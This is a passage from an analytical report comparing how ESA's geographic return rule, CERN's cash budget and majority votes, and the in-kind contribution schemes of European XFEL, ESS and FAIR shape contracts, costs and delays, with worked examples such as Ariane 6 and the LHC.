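ESA's Council weights contracts by their technological interest. If it gave routine building work a weight of 0.5, for example, a €10 million construction contract would count as €5 million. Without weighting, ESA could give one country contracts for rocket engines and another contracts for car parks, and report that both had received a fair share.

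ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every three years. The Convention sets a floor of 0.8, which the Council can raise but cannot lower. If a state is below the floor at a review, the director general must propose ways to correct this within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, the director general's next proposals must give the correction priority over those rules.

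By 1996 the Council had raised the minimum coefficient to 0.96, and Sweden and Switzerland were below it. Ministers agreed to correct this with special measures worth 33 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), according to ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997). Members whose surplus exceeded 10 million ECU had to cover the cost. The ministers also guaranteed every member a coefficient of at least 0.9 for mandatory activities at each three-year review.

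European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA achieves a ratio of 0.9 to 0.95 for all members over five years. This can only be a minimum, because under the Convention's formula the members' ratios, weighted by contributions, average exactly 1. If some members are below 1, others must be above it.

### A state that pays 20 percent and receives 17

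Suppose ESA has awarded contracts with a weighted value of €10 billion. One state has paid 20 percent of the contributions, and its firms have won €1.7 billion, or 17 percent of the total. Its coefficient is 17 divided by 20, or 0.85. That is above the Convention's floor of 0.8 but well below the 0.96 that applied in 1996.

A balanced share would be €2 billion, so the state is €300 million short. ESA cannot take signed contracts away from other countries' firms, so it has to make up the difference with new ones. If it gave extra contracts only to this state, it would need to award €375 million, because each new contract also increases the total. More realistically, ESA might place another €5 billion of contracts over the next three years. The state's firms would have to win €1.3 billion of that, or 26 percent, while the state kept paying 20 percent. For those three years, ESA's buyers would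 have a reason to prefer the state's firms even when others made better offers.

ESA can also change what the state pays. If its contribution fell to 17 percent, its coefficient would be 1 without any new contracts. In 1997 ministers adopted a version of this for new optional development programs. A state that pledged €100 million could pay from €80 million to €120 million, depending on how much work its firms received in the winning bid.

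### What the rule means for a bidder

A company that wants to lead an ESA project has to choose subcontractors partly by nationality, so that the team roughly matches the countries paying for the project. ESA also calculates each country's return in contracts separately for each program, and does not let a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another. A firm may therefore need a Norwegian supplier for one satellite and a Portuguese supplier for the next, even if a single supplier could make the same part for both.

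ESA also has to decide which country a company belongs to, which is not obvious when an Airbus subsidiary does the work. It considers where the company has its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where the work will take place. ESA sends auditors to check, especially in countries that are short of contracts.

*European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain* (Zervos, 2018) describes a guide that ESA introduced in 2012 to apply the rule to subcontractors as well. Mergers had left Europe with a few very large space companies, and contracts with them no longer spread the work as widely as ESA wanted.

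### Ariane 6

ESA's members decided to develop Ariane 6 in December 2014, when SpaceX was starting to take commercial customers from Ariane 5. They wanted a rocket that would cost about half as much to launch as Ariane 5. According to ESA's *Analysing the impacts of both the Ariane 5 and Vega programme*, they also changed how the sector worked, so that industry would share responsibility, cost and risk with the agency. The lead company was the Franco-German firm now called ArianeGroup.

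France paid a little over half of the development cost and Germany about a fifth. The division of production follows the money fairly closely, as the 2025 subscriptions for operating the rocket show:

| | Operating support pledged in 2025 | Share | Main work on the rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €537 million | 53% | Main stage, main engine, booster nozzles |
| Germany | €159 million | 16% | Upper stage, tanks |
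| Italy | €101 million | 10% | Booster casings |
| Spain | €73 million | 7% | Composite structures |
| Switzerland | €42 million | 4% | Nose fairing |
| Belgium | €36 million | 4% | Valves, steering equipment |
| Six other states | €73 million | 7% | Smaller parts |

Workers assemble the main stage at Les Mureaux, near Paris, and the upper stage in Bremen. A cargo ship carries the finished pieces from European ports to the launch site in French Guiana.

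ESA planned the first flight of Ariane 6 for 2020, but the rocket did not fly until 9 July 2024. Development cost about €4 billion, including a new launch pad. Ariane 5 had made its last flight a year earlier, so Europe had no heavy rocket of its own for that year. In 2024 the EU had to launch four of its Galileo navigation satellites on SpaceX rockets.

It is hard to say how much of the four-year delay came from geographic return. The pandemic slowed the work, and engineers had trouble with the ground equipment and the upper stage, as they might have with any new rocket. Having so many sites probably added to the delay, since a problem at one of them holds up final assembly.

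The members had also hoped that Ariane 6 would not need regular subsidies. But in November 2023, at the Seville meeting that produced ESA's *Resolution on Lifting Europe’s Ambitions for a Green and Sustainable Future* (2023), they agreed to support its operation with up to €340 million a year. Bruegel's *Can Europe make its space launch industry competitive* (2023) put ESA's planned spending on all space transport that year at about €880 million, or 12.6 percent of a €7 billion budget.

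The €1.02 billion that twelve states pledged in Bremen would pay for three years at the Seville ceiling. They also pledged €454 million, in 2022 prices, to a separate program that supports the rocket's operation from 2023 to 2028, but covered less than half of the €304 million that ESA wanted for adapting the rocket. Under new arrangements, Arianespace, which sells the launches, and ArianeGroup take full responsibility for operating and marketing Ariane 6, according to Space & Defense's *Two arrangements mark a new step for Ariane 6 and Vega-C exploitation*. They will receive a guaranteed subsidy from states that expect the factories to stay where they are.

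### Comparison with Falcon 9

SpaceX makes most of its Falcon 9 rocket itself, largely at one site near Los Angeles, and can choose or drop a supplier without asking a government. The company reported spending about $300 million to develop the first version, which flew in 2010. Ariane 6 cost more than ten times as much to develop. The totals are not quite comparable, since the first Falcon 9 could lift only about half as much as the larger version of Ariane 6, and the European figure includes the launch pad.

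NASA checked SpaceX's figures in 2011 and estimated that developing Falcon 9 in NASA's traditional way would have cost about $4 billion. NASA has no geographic return rule, although members of Congress care a lot about where it spends its money. So a cost gap as large as that between Falcon 9 and Ariane 6 can arise within one country, from the way an agency specifies, buys and supervises a rocket.

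The launch rates are even further apart. SpaceX launched 96 times in 2023, and Europe three times. About two-thirds of the SpaceX flights carried satellites for Starlink, the company's own internet service, leaving about 30 for other customers. Ariane 6 had made five successful flights by January 2026, according to SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address*.

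A factory that makes thirty rockets a year can spread its fixed costs over many more launches than one that makes four. Reusable rockets also depend on volume. Pierre Lionnet and a co-author estimated in 2021 that one pays for itself only at six to nine launches a year or more, and European governments alone had few heavy satellites to launch. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, told SpaceNews in 2024 that American public spending on space was six times Europe's.

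Geographic return may have mattered more in an earlier decision. In 1999 ESA started a program to develop technology for reusable rockets, then put it on hold because members disagreed about how to distribute the resources. It began a successor in 2004. Low demand was probably still the main reason Europe did not build a reusable rocket, but the disagreement delayed preparation by several years.

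### Estimates of the rule's cost

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing ESA's geographic return in a report on competitiveness for the European Commission, arguing that fixed shares fragment European industry and make it slow to adapt. That April, Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, had asked ESA only to consider revising where it applied the rule. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) quotes both recommendations.

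Their reasoning is plausible, but there seems to be no good public estimate of what the rule costs. Zervos, an economist who criticizes the rule for allocating money by origin instead of efficiency, explains that ESA publishes only data that all its members agree to release. The best figures he could find were for 2005, when ESA placed 778 contracts and 353 work orders but issued more than 2,300 notices changing existing contracts. It negotiated 251 contracts directly, each with a single supplier, and awarded 238 through open competition.

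These figures suggest weak competition and a lot of renegotiation. Zervos attributes the weak competition to both geographic return and mergers among Europe's space companies, and does not separate their effects. Frequent contract changes are also normal when a contractor is developing something new. Measuring the cost of the rule properly would require comparing a winning bid with the bid the same company would have made if free to choose its suppliers. The companies could probably make that comparison, but they have little reason to publish it.

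Most of the quantitative studies measure the benefits of ESA spending. An evaluation published by the UK government estimated a direct economic return of £7.49 for every pound the UK contributed to ESA. It found that £1 million of ESA contracts raised a firm's value added per worker by 3.9 percent on average, and its research spending by 6.6 percent, though the effect on research spending disappeared within ten years. In ESA's *Evaluation of the Launchers Programme*, each euro spent on European launchers was associated with about 2.2 euros of value added across the economy, and each euro spent on the smaller Vega rocket with 1.4 euros.

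Neither evaluation shows that geographic return is worth having, because a British firm might gain just as much from a contract it won in open competition. The rule mainly affects which countries benefit, since a country whose firms lost in open competition would gain nothing.

### Why members keep the rule

National politicians find it much easier to defend a payment to ESA if they can point to the contracts their country's companies receive in return. Zervos accepts this argument despite his criticisms, and governments act as if it were true. The UK government, for example, describes a "concerted and successful effort" by its space agency to raise the country's industrial return. Smaller states have an even stronger reason to insist on proportional contracts, because France, Germany and Italy already have the large companies that would win most open competitions.

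ESA's budget has grown under the rule. Governments pledged a record €22.3 billion in Bremen, 31 percent more than in 2022 (17 percent after inflation), according to ESA (2025). Canada, which is not a full member but receives a similar return, pledged about four times as much as before. The growth cannot all be due to geographic return, because the rule had changed little since 2022. Russia's war against Ukraine and doubts about the United States had made governments more willing to pay for their own satellites and rockets, and in Bremen they gave ESA a clear role in defense for the first time.

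Ariane's history is a better argument for the rule. European governments also divided the work on Ariane rockets in proportion to their contributions, and from the 1980s to the early 2010s Arianespace held up to 60 percent of the commercial market for launches to geostationary orbit, where most communications satellites then went. Rockets built this way could evidently compete with other expensive rockets, but they could not match the prices of a company that launched far more often and reused its first stages.

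Without the rule, some governments would probably spend the money on national programs, which could increase duplication in Europe. The Belfer Center already considers fragmentation the largest source of inefficiency in European space procurement, because each national satellite constellation has its own interfaces.

### How the European Union awards contracts

The EU runs its own space programs, chiefly Galileo for navigation and Copernicus for Earth observation. It awards contracts by competition and guarantees no country a share. Its main research program, Horizon Europe, also selects proposals on merit, although it reserves a small part of its budget for countries that usually win little funding.

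The EU can do without geographic return largely because of how it collects money. Governments agree on a general budget for seven years at a time, and a country whose firms lose the Galileo contracts cannot withdraw its share of the program's funding. At ESA, that country could subscribe less to the next navigation program. A government can also accept winning few space contracts more easily if its country does well from the EU's farm or regional funds.

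The two systems overlap. ESA manages much of the work on Galileo and Copernicus for the EU, under agreements with their own contracting rules, and its members have committed €3.1 billion of their own, in 2019 prices, to the current phase of Copernicus. *The Draghi Report* (2024), a reply from ESPI, a space-policy institute in Vienna, criticized Draghi for praising the EU's programs without recognizing how much they depend on ESA. The EU's programs show that competition can work in the space sector, but they rely partly on an agency and an industry that geographic return helped to build.

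More European space contracts may follow EU rules in future. The Aerospace Corporation's *Europe may see shift in space priorities in EU budget proposal* (2026) describes an analysis by Mick Gleason, who expects the sector to center less on ESA and more on the EU under the EU budget proposed for 2028 onward. Governments were still negotiating that budget in October 2026.

### Looser rules and the launcher competition

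ESA responded to Draghi by keeping the rule but applying it more loosely. In December 2024 a review team from governments, industry and the agency recommended fewer separate return calculations and broader, more flexible programs. Aschbacher said there was "no question" of dropping the rule.

ESA also planned to let a winning company choose its own team, first for launch contracts and later for satellites (Advanced Television, *ESA introduces Fair Return structure*, 2024). Governments would then adjust their contributions to match where the work went, much as ministers had planned in 1997. Some industry officials doubted that governments would accept this (de Selding, *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*).

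The first trial was the European Launcher Challenge, a competition to support new private rocket companies. ESA's head of space transport promised that there would be "no constraints on geo-return". Five companies qualified, and in Bremen governments pledged €902 million, most of which they assigned to particular rockets:

| | Total pledged | To rockets from its own companies | To foreign rockets | Not yet assigned |
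|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €363.5 million | €357.4 million | €6.1 million | — |
| France | €179.0 million | €179.0 million | — | — |
| Spain | €169.0 million | €169.0 million | — | — |
| United Kingdom | €144.0 million | €21.7 million | €10.0 million | €112.3 million |

Germany, France and Spain thus gave more than 99 percent of their money to their own companies, a larger share than ESA's ordinary rules require. The companies did gain the freedom to buy parts wherever they like. But governments knew which companies had qualified before they pledged money, so they could fund their own companies without a rule requiring it. Reinhilde Veugelers, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, had warned of this outcome in an article carried by Nordot, saying Europe should avoid "a war where we each subsidise our own players".

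Besides Ariane 6 and Vega-C, Europe now has five small-rocket projects competing for a limited number of satellites. Competition may reduce the number of projects if ESA and the EU buy launches only from the best, but each government will be under pressure to keep its own company going.

Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to merge their satellite businesses, and Aschbacher has said that ESA will take the merger into account in its industrial policy, according to Agence Europe's *According to Josef Aschbacher, merger of satellite divisions*. If the merger goes ahead, ESA will have fewer large bidders to choose from, and more of the argument over national shares will be about which of the merged company's factories gets the work.

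Aschbacher still named "de-bureaucratisation and de-fragmentation" as priorities at a forum with industry in September 2026, according to ESA (2026). Companies there again asked for simpler and faster procedures. ESA's ministers will meet in Rome on 15 December 2026, mainly to discuss exploration, and will not make their next large funding decisions until 2028.

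## CERN: a common cash budget and majority votes

CERN collects money from European governments, as ESA does, but doesn't guarantee any of them a fixed share of the contracts. Its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides two beams of protons that travel in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring. Critics of ITER often cite the LHC as proof that a multinational project can go well. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2015) quotes one of them, Nigel Lockyer, then director of the American laboratory Fermilab, who called CERN "super-successful" and gave ITER as an example of poor project management.

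The LHC succeeded scientifically. In 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, the particle they had most wanted to find. But it started years late and over budget.

### One state, one vote

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the Council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting. Approving a new program, appointing a director-general or setting the members' shares needs two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. At ITER, by contrast, any of the seven members can block the total budget.

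CERN's members pay in cash. Every three years the Council sets their shares according to average national income, and it can cap the largest share. A state that owes more than two years' dues normally loses its vote. New members pay toward what the others have already spent on equipment. The money goes to one organization with a single staff, who may not take instructions from any government.

CERN tries to spread its contracts among countries, but its rule is much looser than ESA's. It normally buys from the lowest bidder that meets the specification. If that bidder comes from a country that already gets its fair share, a firm from a country that gets less than its share can win the order by matching the price, as long as its own bid was within 20 percent of the lowest. For example, if the lowest bid is 10 million francs and the second firm bids 11.5 million, the second firm can take the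 contract for 10 million, and CERN pays no extra.

### How the members approved the LHC

Formally, two-thirds of the members could have approved the LHC. But Schopper, CERN's director-general in the 1980s, explains that the LHC belonged to the basic program, in which every member had to take part. In practice, no member could vote against it.

According to CERN, most members voted for the LHC in June 1994, five of them subject to confirmation by their governments. Germany and the United Kingdom did not. A British minister told the House of Lords that the two countries first wanted to settle whether the host states, France and Switzerland, would pay extra (Hansard, 1994). The hosts promised voluntary contributions, and the Council approved the project by consensus that December.

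CERN (1994) put the cost of the LHC at 2,660 million Swiss francs. To begin research by 2002, CERN needed 500 million more than its expected income. The Council chose a slower plan, under which the LHC would start in 2004 at a collision energy of 10 trillion electronvolts (TeV) and reach 14 TeV in 2008 (CERN 1994). Members' dues would not rise with inflation for three years, then would rise by 1 percent a year, half the expected rate of inflation.

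The Council also gave the largest payers more power over the budget. The finance committee's recommendation on the annual budget now needed the support of a majority of members that together paid at least 70 percent of the total. States that together paid more than 30 percent could therefore block a recommendation.

Germany and the United Kingdom together paid more than a third of CERN's budget, and in 1996 both wanted large cuts. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997) reports that Germany threatened to leave and rejoin on different terms. The threat was credible because Spain had once left CERN and later returned. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the director-general, said it was clear that "outvoting them wouldn't lead to a stable solution". The Council cut all members' dues by 7.5 percent in 1997, compared with the level planned in 1994, and by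 9.3 percent from 2001.

At the same meeting, the Council decided to build the whole machine in one stage by 2005, because the United States, Japan and other non-members had promised to help. The American share was $530 million, about $200 million of it for the accelerator and the rest for the detectors. The United States supplied it in kind so that the money would go to American scientists and firms. The new plan had no reserve for unexpected costs.

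CERN's voting rules probably make its routine business easier, since a small member can't block the annual budget. But they did not let a majority impose the LHC or its cost on the countries that paid most.

### The 2001 overrun

In September 2001, CERN's managers revealed that costs had risen by 850 million francs, or a third of the 2.6 billion budget. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists the main reasons:

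| Extra cost | Million Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Assembling the superconducting magnets | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing network | 120 |
| Digging the cavern for the CMS detector | 70 |
| Less money than expected from non-members | 50 |
| Larger CERN contribution to the detectors | 50 |
| Smaller items | 80 |

Luciano Maiani, then director-general, said that only 480 million of this, or 18 percent of the budget, was for things in the original plan. CERN's general budget was supposed to cover the rest.

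Most of these costs could have arisen in a national project. The members contributed to the overrun by approving a plan with no reserve while cutting CERN's income, by about 900 million francs according to its research director, Roger Cashmore. The Council's German vice president, Hermann Schunck, blamed the managers, who had started new programs despite the tight budget.

An outside committee chaired by Robert Aymar, who was then running ITER, also blamed them. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that CERN had left staff salaries out of its cost calculations. Aymar pointed out that this could lead managers to keep a job in-house when a contractor would do it for less.

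The members were unwilling to pay much more, and most of the money came from CERN's existing budget, according to Physics World. CERN moved the LHC's start to 2007, spread the payments out until 2010 and cut other research. It planned to run two older accelerators less and then shut them down for at least a year, and it moved some of their engineers to the LHC.

CERN could do this because its Council approves a total budget and leaves managers largely free to move money within it. Schopper recalls that managers of the previous collider had a slogan, "time is our contingency". But the LHC's accounts omit part of its cost, because they don't include the experiments that CERN gave up to pay for it. ITER has only one machine, so it has no other research to cut.

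### Late start and final cost

CERN sent the first beam around the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, an electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test, and the escaping helium damaged dozens of magnets. CERN had to pay for the repairs from its normal budget. The first collisions came on 23 November 2009, about four years later than planned in 1996. The LHC ran at half its design energy in 2010 and reached 13 TeV in 2015.

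CERN gives these construction costs, in millions of Swiss francs:

| | Materials | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its areas | 3,756 | 1,224 | 4,980 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 493 | 869 | 1,362 |
| CERN's share of the computing | 83 | 85 | 168 |
| Total | 4,332 | 2,178 | 6,510 |

The accelerator's materials cost 44 percent more than the 2.6 billion francs in the 1996 plan, but the two figures probably cover different things. CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001) estimated the overrun at about 20 percent. Physics World reported a new cost of 3.7 billion francs for the accelerator, which, with a 20 percent overrun, implies an original budget of about 3.1 billion for the same scope. The final cost was within 2 percent of the 3.7 billion. On that basis, the LHC went about 20 percent over budget, and nearly all of the increase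 was known by 2001.

That is a good result for a new kind of machine, and better than ITER's. The LHC also had several advantages that ITER lacked.

### What the LHC inherited

CERN put the LHC in a tunnel it had dug in the 1980s for the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). Schopper, who was in charge of building LEP, says it needed a ring of only 20 to 22 kilometers. CERN dug 27 kilometers so that a proton collider could use the tunnel later. The longer route put about 5 kilometers of the tunnel through bad rock under the Jura mountains, where water broke in and delayed LEP by about a year. LEP's budget and schedule absorbed one of the LHC's largest risks. Schopper doubts that the members would have approved the LHC without an existing tunnel.

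CERN also had refrigeration plants, assembly halls, a chain of older accelerators to feed protons into the ring, and a staff who had already built several large machines. ITER's members had to choose a site, clear it, and staff an organization before they could start building.

An economic study that Schopper discusses put the LHC's total cost, including the detectors and years of operation, at €13.5 billion. The study attributed only 10 percent of CERN's general overheads to the LHC, assuming CERN would have paid them anyway. Attributing 75 percent would add several billion euros.

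Experience also helped CERN buy parts. When a part needs a lot of development, CERN usually builds a prototype itself and signs a contract only once the design works. It then shares what it has learned with the supplier, and its engineers stay in contact during production. Schopper considers this essential for avoiding overruns and late deliveries, although prototypes also accounted for 150 million francs of the 2001 overrun. ITER's central engineers would find it harder to work this way, because the domestic agencies hold most of the supply contracts.

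### The detectors

The LHC's detectors record what comes out of the collisions. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, were international projects built by hundreds of universities and laboratories, mostly through in-kind contributions, under memoranda that were not legally binding. CERN contributed 14 percent of the materials budget for ATLAS and 20 percent for CMS (Cid Vidal, *LHC Cost*). All the LHC detectors together cost about 1,500 million francs in materials (CERN, *LHC the guide*, 2017).

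This system began with LEP, when CERN had almost no money left for experiments. Countries wanted to make their components at home, partly to gain the technology, much as ITER's members did later.

Each collaboration has a board that represents all its institutes. The board elects a spokesperson for a fixed term and decides on the research and new members. Funding agencies supervise the money through a separate review board. CERN can refuse an experiment, and it appoints a technical coordinator to monitor the design and schedule. The collaborations have no legal identity and no chief executive, and they decide by consensus.

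This arrangement could have caused the same problems as ITER's, but the people involved had different incentives. A physicist who spends ten years on one part of a detector gets no results unless the rest works, and everyone in the collaboration signs its papers. Schopper once proposed that only those who had worked on an analysis should sign its paper, but the LEP collaborations refused. There were also no military or industrial secrets to protect.

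Detectors are also easier to divide than a fusion reactor. They consist of layers around the collision point, and different groups can build and test these layers separately. If one layer performs badly, the measurements get worse but the other layers still work, whereas a badly shaped section of ITER's vessel can stop the whole assembly. CERN also had two general-purpose detectors with different designs. Bill Willis, who led the American team on ATLAS, said that "the goal is that at least one of them works."

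Regular reviews helped expose delays. In 2002 CMS began reviewing manufacturing progress together with the remaining cost (CERN, 2002). Another report to the funding agencies that year compared a detector's spending with the costs in its memorandum. By the end of 2001, the collaboration had committed 92 percent of the magnet budget and 39 percent of the instrument budget.

Schopper says the collaborations kept to their schedules and budgets, but he helped design the system and his verdict seems a little generous. CERN's own contribution to the detectors rose by 50 million francs, and the builders had three more years because the accelerator was late. The 1,500 million also excludes salaries. CERN spent 869 million francs on staff for its share of the detectors and 493 million on materials. If the universities' staff costs were similar, the detectors' real cost was far above the published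 total.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometers around that, unlike the LHC, would need a new tunnel. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, 2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion, and *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) puts it at $19 billion. Both figures are probably conversions of the same estimate, about 15 billion Swiss francs. Without adjusting for inflation, that is four times what CERN spent on materials for the LHC accelerator, or three times the accelerator's cost with staff included.

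CERN has been aiming for a Council decision in about 2028, with construction in the 2030s and the first collisions in the 2040s. Feresin and the physicist Canelli say in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) that the scientific case is strong. The funding is not settled, and in October 2026 WinFuture expected difficult negotiations.

CERN is unlikely to find the 15 billion francs for its new collider by closing smaller experiments and borrowing against future dues, so it will need more money from its members or from other countries. Russia helped with the LHC but is unlikely to contribute this time, because CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. If CERN makes the collider part of its basic program, as it did with the LHC, a single member could block it by voting against it.

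## European XFEL, ESS and FAIR: research facilities built from contributed parts

Like CERN's detectors, the newer European XFEL, ESS and FAIR depend on contributed parts, but they sign a formal agreement for each part. They also receive a much larger share of their funding in cash than ITER does.

The European XFEL, near Hamburg, uses a superconducting accelerator to produce up to 27,000 X-ray flashes a second for studying molecules and materials. The European Spallation Source (ESS), in Lund, Sweden, will fire protons at a metal target to release neutrons. FAIR, in Darmstadt, will accelerate ions in an underground ring 1,100 meters around to study atomic nuclei and dense matter.

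### Shares, costs and dates

| | European XFEL | ESS | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | German company | Consortium under EU law | German company |
| Host's share | Germany, over half | Sweden and Denmark, 47.5% of construction | Germany, 81% of the cash |
| Share paid in kind | About 50% | About 38% | Probably about 18% |
| Planned opening | 2016 | 2023 | Late 2010s |
| Actual or latest date | 2017 | 2027 | 2028, reduced version |
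| Early cost | €1,147 million (2005 prices) | €1,843 million limit (2013 prices) | €1,027 million (2005 prices) |
| Later cost | €1.2 billion (2005 prices) | — | €3.3 billion (mixed prices), reduced version |

The European XFEL company began in September 2009 with DESY, Hamburg's accelerator laboratory, as its only shareholder. By the end of 2024 it had thirteen, according to European XFEL's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*. FAIR's majority shareholder is GSI, the heavy-ion laboratory beside it.

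Prat (2012), who coordinated the European XFEL's in-kind contributions, put the facility's construction cost at €1,147 million in 2005 prices. Kozielski and Bonucci (2017), in *Management and Controls of In-Kind Contributions to the European XFEL facility*, put it at €1.2 billion in the same prices, about 5 percent more. The full overrun was probably larger, because the project discovered a funding shortfall in 2011 and the 2012 figure may already include part of that shortfall.

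The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015) limited the cost of ESS to €1,843 million in January 2013 prices. According to ESS, the two host countries pay 47.5 percent of construction, almost all in cash, and the other members contribute the rest, about 70 percent of it in kind. In-kind contributions therefore make up about 38 percent of the total, slightly more than the 35 percent that ESS managers described to the OECD as just about manageable. In 2021 the ESS Council postponed the opening from 2023 to 2027.

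FAIR's first cost estimate was €1,027 million in 2005 prices, according to the company's annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*. By the end of 2025, the shareholders' contributions came to €2,150 million in the same prices, a little over twice that estimate, although for a smaller facility. GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023) put the budget for a reduced first stage at about €3.3 billion, and GSI/FAIR (2026) still gave that figure in April 2026. That is about three times the first estimate, but it includes two decades of inflation.

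In December 2025 FAIR's Council set the cash budget for the reduced stage at €2.69 billion. If the €3.3 billion covers the same work, in-kind contributions make up the remaining €600 million or so.

### How a part earns credit

By the end of 2013, nine countries had agreed to supply the European XFEL with 76 in-kind contributions through 21 institutes. The contributions had a combined value of €560 million in 2005 prices, based on a cost book that listed an agreed value for each part. Prat (2014), in *Management and control of IKCs*, explains how the company checked and credited them:

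1. An institute proposes a contribution and a review committee examines it. The company's Management Board approves contributions worth less than €1 million, and its Council approves larger ones.
2. The institute and the company sign an agreement with a series of milestones, each with a date and criteria for acceptance.
3. When the institute reaches a milestone, the company's engineers check the documents, test results and equipment against the criteria.
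4. The engineers and administrators sign a certificate, the Management Board approves it, and the company credits the institute's country with part of the agreed value.
5. The company takes ownership of the complete contribution after a final acceptance.

The 76 contributions had about 580 milestones, each worth just under €1 million of credit on average. A country could earn credit for a design or a prototype long before it delivered a working part. By the end of 2013 the institutes had passed 188 milestones but completed only three contributions.

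At ESS, a country receives credit only after its partner institute has finished the work and the Council has evaluated a final report, according to ESS's *In-Kind Contributions*. ESS (2017) allowed 45 days to evaluate the results and 90 days to approve them. This keeps ESS from giving credit for a part that never works, but a partner may spend money for years before its government receives any credit.

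The cost books also fix values in the prices of a past year. The European XFEL's construction cost was €1.15 billion in 2005 prices and €1.43 billion in 2013 prices. At that ratio, a country paying cash in 2013 had to pay about €1.24 for every euro it had promised. A country that had promised a part was credited only with the part's 2005 value, regardless of its final cost. In *Build on Lessons Learnt on IK Contributions*, Aspinall (2022) advised ESS to consider inflation rates carefully when discussing each country's allocation, and Zambelli (2022) advised projects to agree early on how they will deliver and accept parts.

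### Who pays when a part costs more or comes late

At the European XFEL, a contributor whose part cost more than the agreed value normally paid the difference. Prat lists this transfer of risk among the main attractions of in-kind payment for a project. There were two exceptions. If the price of a material such as copper or steel had risen exceptionally, a panel of experts could investigate and the Council could raise the part's agreed value. If the original estimate was wrong and the contributor could not or would not pay the difference, the shareholders discussed what to do.

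Raising a part's value doesn't bring in new money. Suppose the Council revalues a part from €10 million to €13 million. The member that made it gets credit for another €3 million and owes that much less toward the rest of the facility, so another member has to pay for whatever the €3 million would have bought. When the shortfall emerged in 2011, the three main shareholders contributed another €145 million in cash, about an eighth of the construction cost.

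Prat recommends helping a contributor that is running late, or finding an alternative, and does not mention fines. If an institute could not find the right material, the company could buy it and send it. If the institute had lost its qualified welders or failed to make the part, the company could give the job to another institute or hire a manufacturer.

The central team also caused some of the problems. It sometimes specified tolerances tighter than necessary, which raised the price. When too many groups had to approve a design, the contributor had to wait before starting production. Prat advises managers to treat contributors as partners rather than vendors, but to verify everything they report.

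### Two Polish parts that FAIR took back

Poland's contribution to FAIR included feed boxes, which supply the superconducting magnets of the main ring, SIS100. Their conceptual design passed review in 2022, according to BDO's *Prüfungsbericht*, an audit of the facility's 2022 accounts that includes a report from FAIR's managers.

By the end of 2025, FAIR and its Polish shareholder had agreed that FAIR would buy two of the boxes on the open market. If a Polish company wins the contract, Poland can ask FAIR to assign it the work. If a company from another country wins, FAIR will have to pay for the boxes itself, and Poland will presumably still owe their value in some other form.

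Poland has also taken on different work. FAIR's Council accepted the first phase of installing and preassembling the accelerator as a new in-kind contribution from a Polish nuclear physics institute. This made sense because Poland could provide skilled staff even if it could not deliver the boxes. But the reassignment came about three years after the design review, and FAIR still had to hold a tender.

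Parts bought centrally can still arrive late. Of the three components that FAIR named as the most critical in 2025, India and Poland were supplying two in kind, but the third was a set of magnets from a commercial supplier, Elytt.

### FAIR's cost problem began before the war

FAIR's members first increased the budget in 2015, to €1,357 million in 2005 prices, because of higher building costs. In 2019 an international review found that the full facility would need up to €1,136 million more, a figure that includes inflation.

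In February 2020 the Council decided to build a smaller version first, with about €681 million more from Germany. A year later FAIR's managers said even this version needed another €593 million. The German research ministry ordered an independent assessment, which put the extra cost at €983 million. The Council heard the result on 22 March 2022, less than a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

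The assessment had started in the summer of 2021, so the war cannot explain most of that increase. At the same meeting, the Council cited the higher cost when it ordered a new review to consider building FAIR in stages.

### What FAIR lost when cooperation with Russia ended

Russia's share of FAIR was 17.45 percent, or €252.8 million, according to *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten im Rahmen des Projektes*, the German government's 2024 reply to parliamentary questions. Russia was also due to supply many of the accelerator's most important components.

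FAIR's other European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia on 17 March 2022 (FAIR, 2022). FAIR then canceled its Russian supply contracts under EU sanctions, and the cancellations took effect by October. It wrote off €27.2 million and had to order replacements.

By December 2022 FAIR's accelerator was 40 percent complete, compared with a planned 60 percent. The managers mainly blamed missing Russian deliveries, but also cited slow contract procedures and long production times in other partner countries. Funding was also uncertain, so FAIR delayed new building contracts until it had more money, and many of the groups making parts for the experiments slowed down or stopped.

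The reviewers, led by former CERN director-general Rolf-Dieter Heuer and the American physicist Robert Tribble, reported in October 2022. According to GSI's *FAIR project evaluated by international group of experts* (2022), they found the scientific program compelling and recommended completing FAIR in steps and capping the cost of the first step.

In March 2023 the Council agreed to build a reduced first stage called First Science. It includes SIS100 but postpones two storage rings and a proton accelerator. At the end of 2022, GSI/FAIR had 90 percent of the components for one of the postponed rings in storage, but only 50 percent of those for SIS100. Managers of an in-kind project can't easily make partners deliver the most urgent parts first.

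### Germany pays the difference

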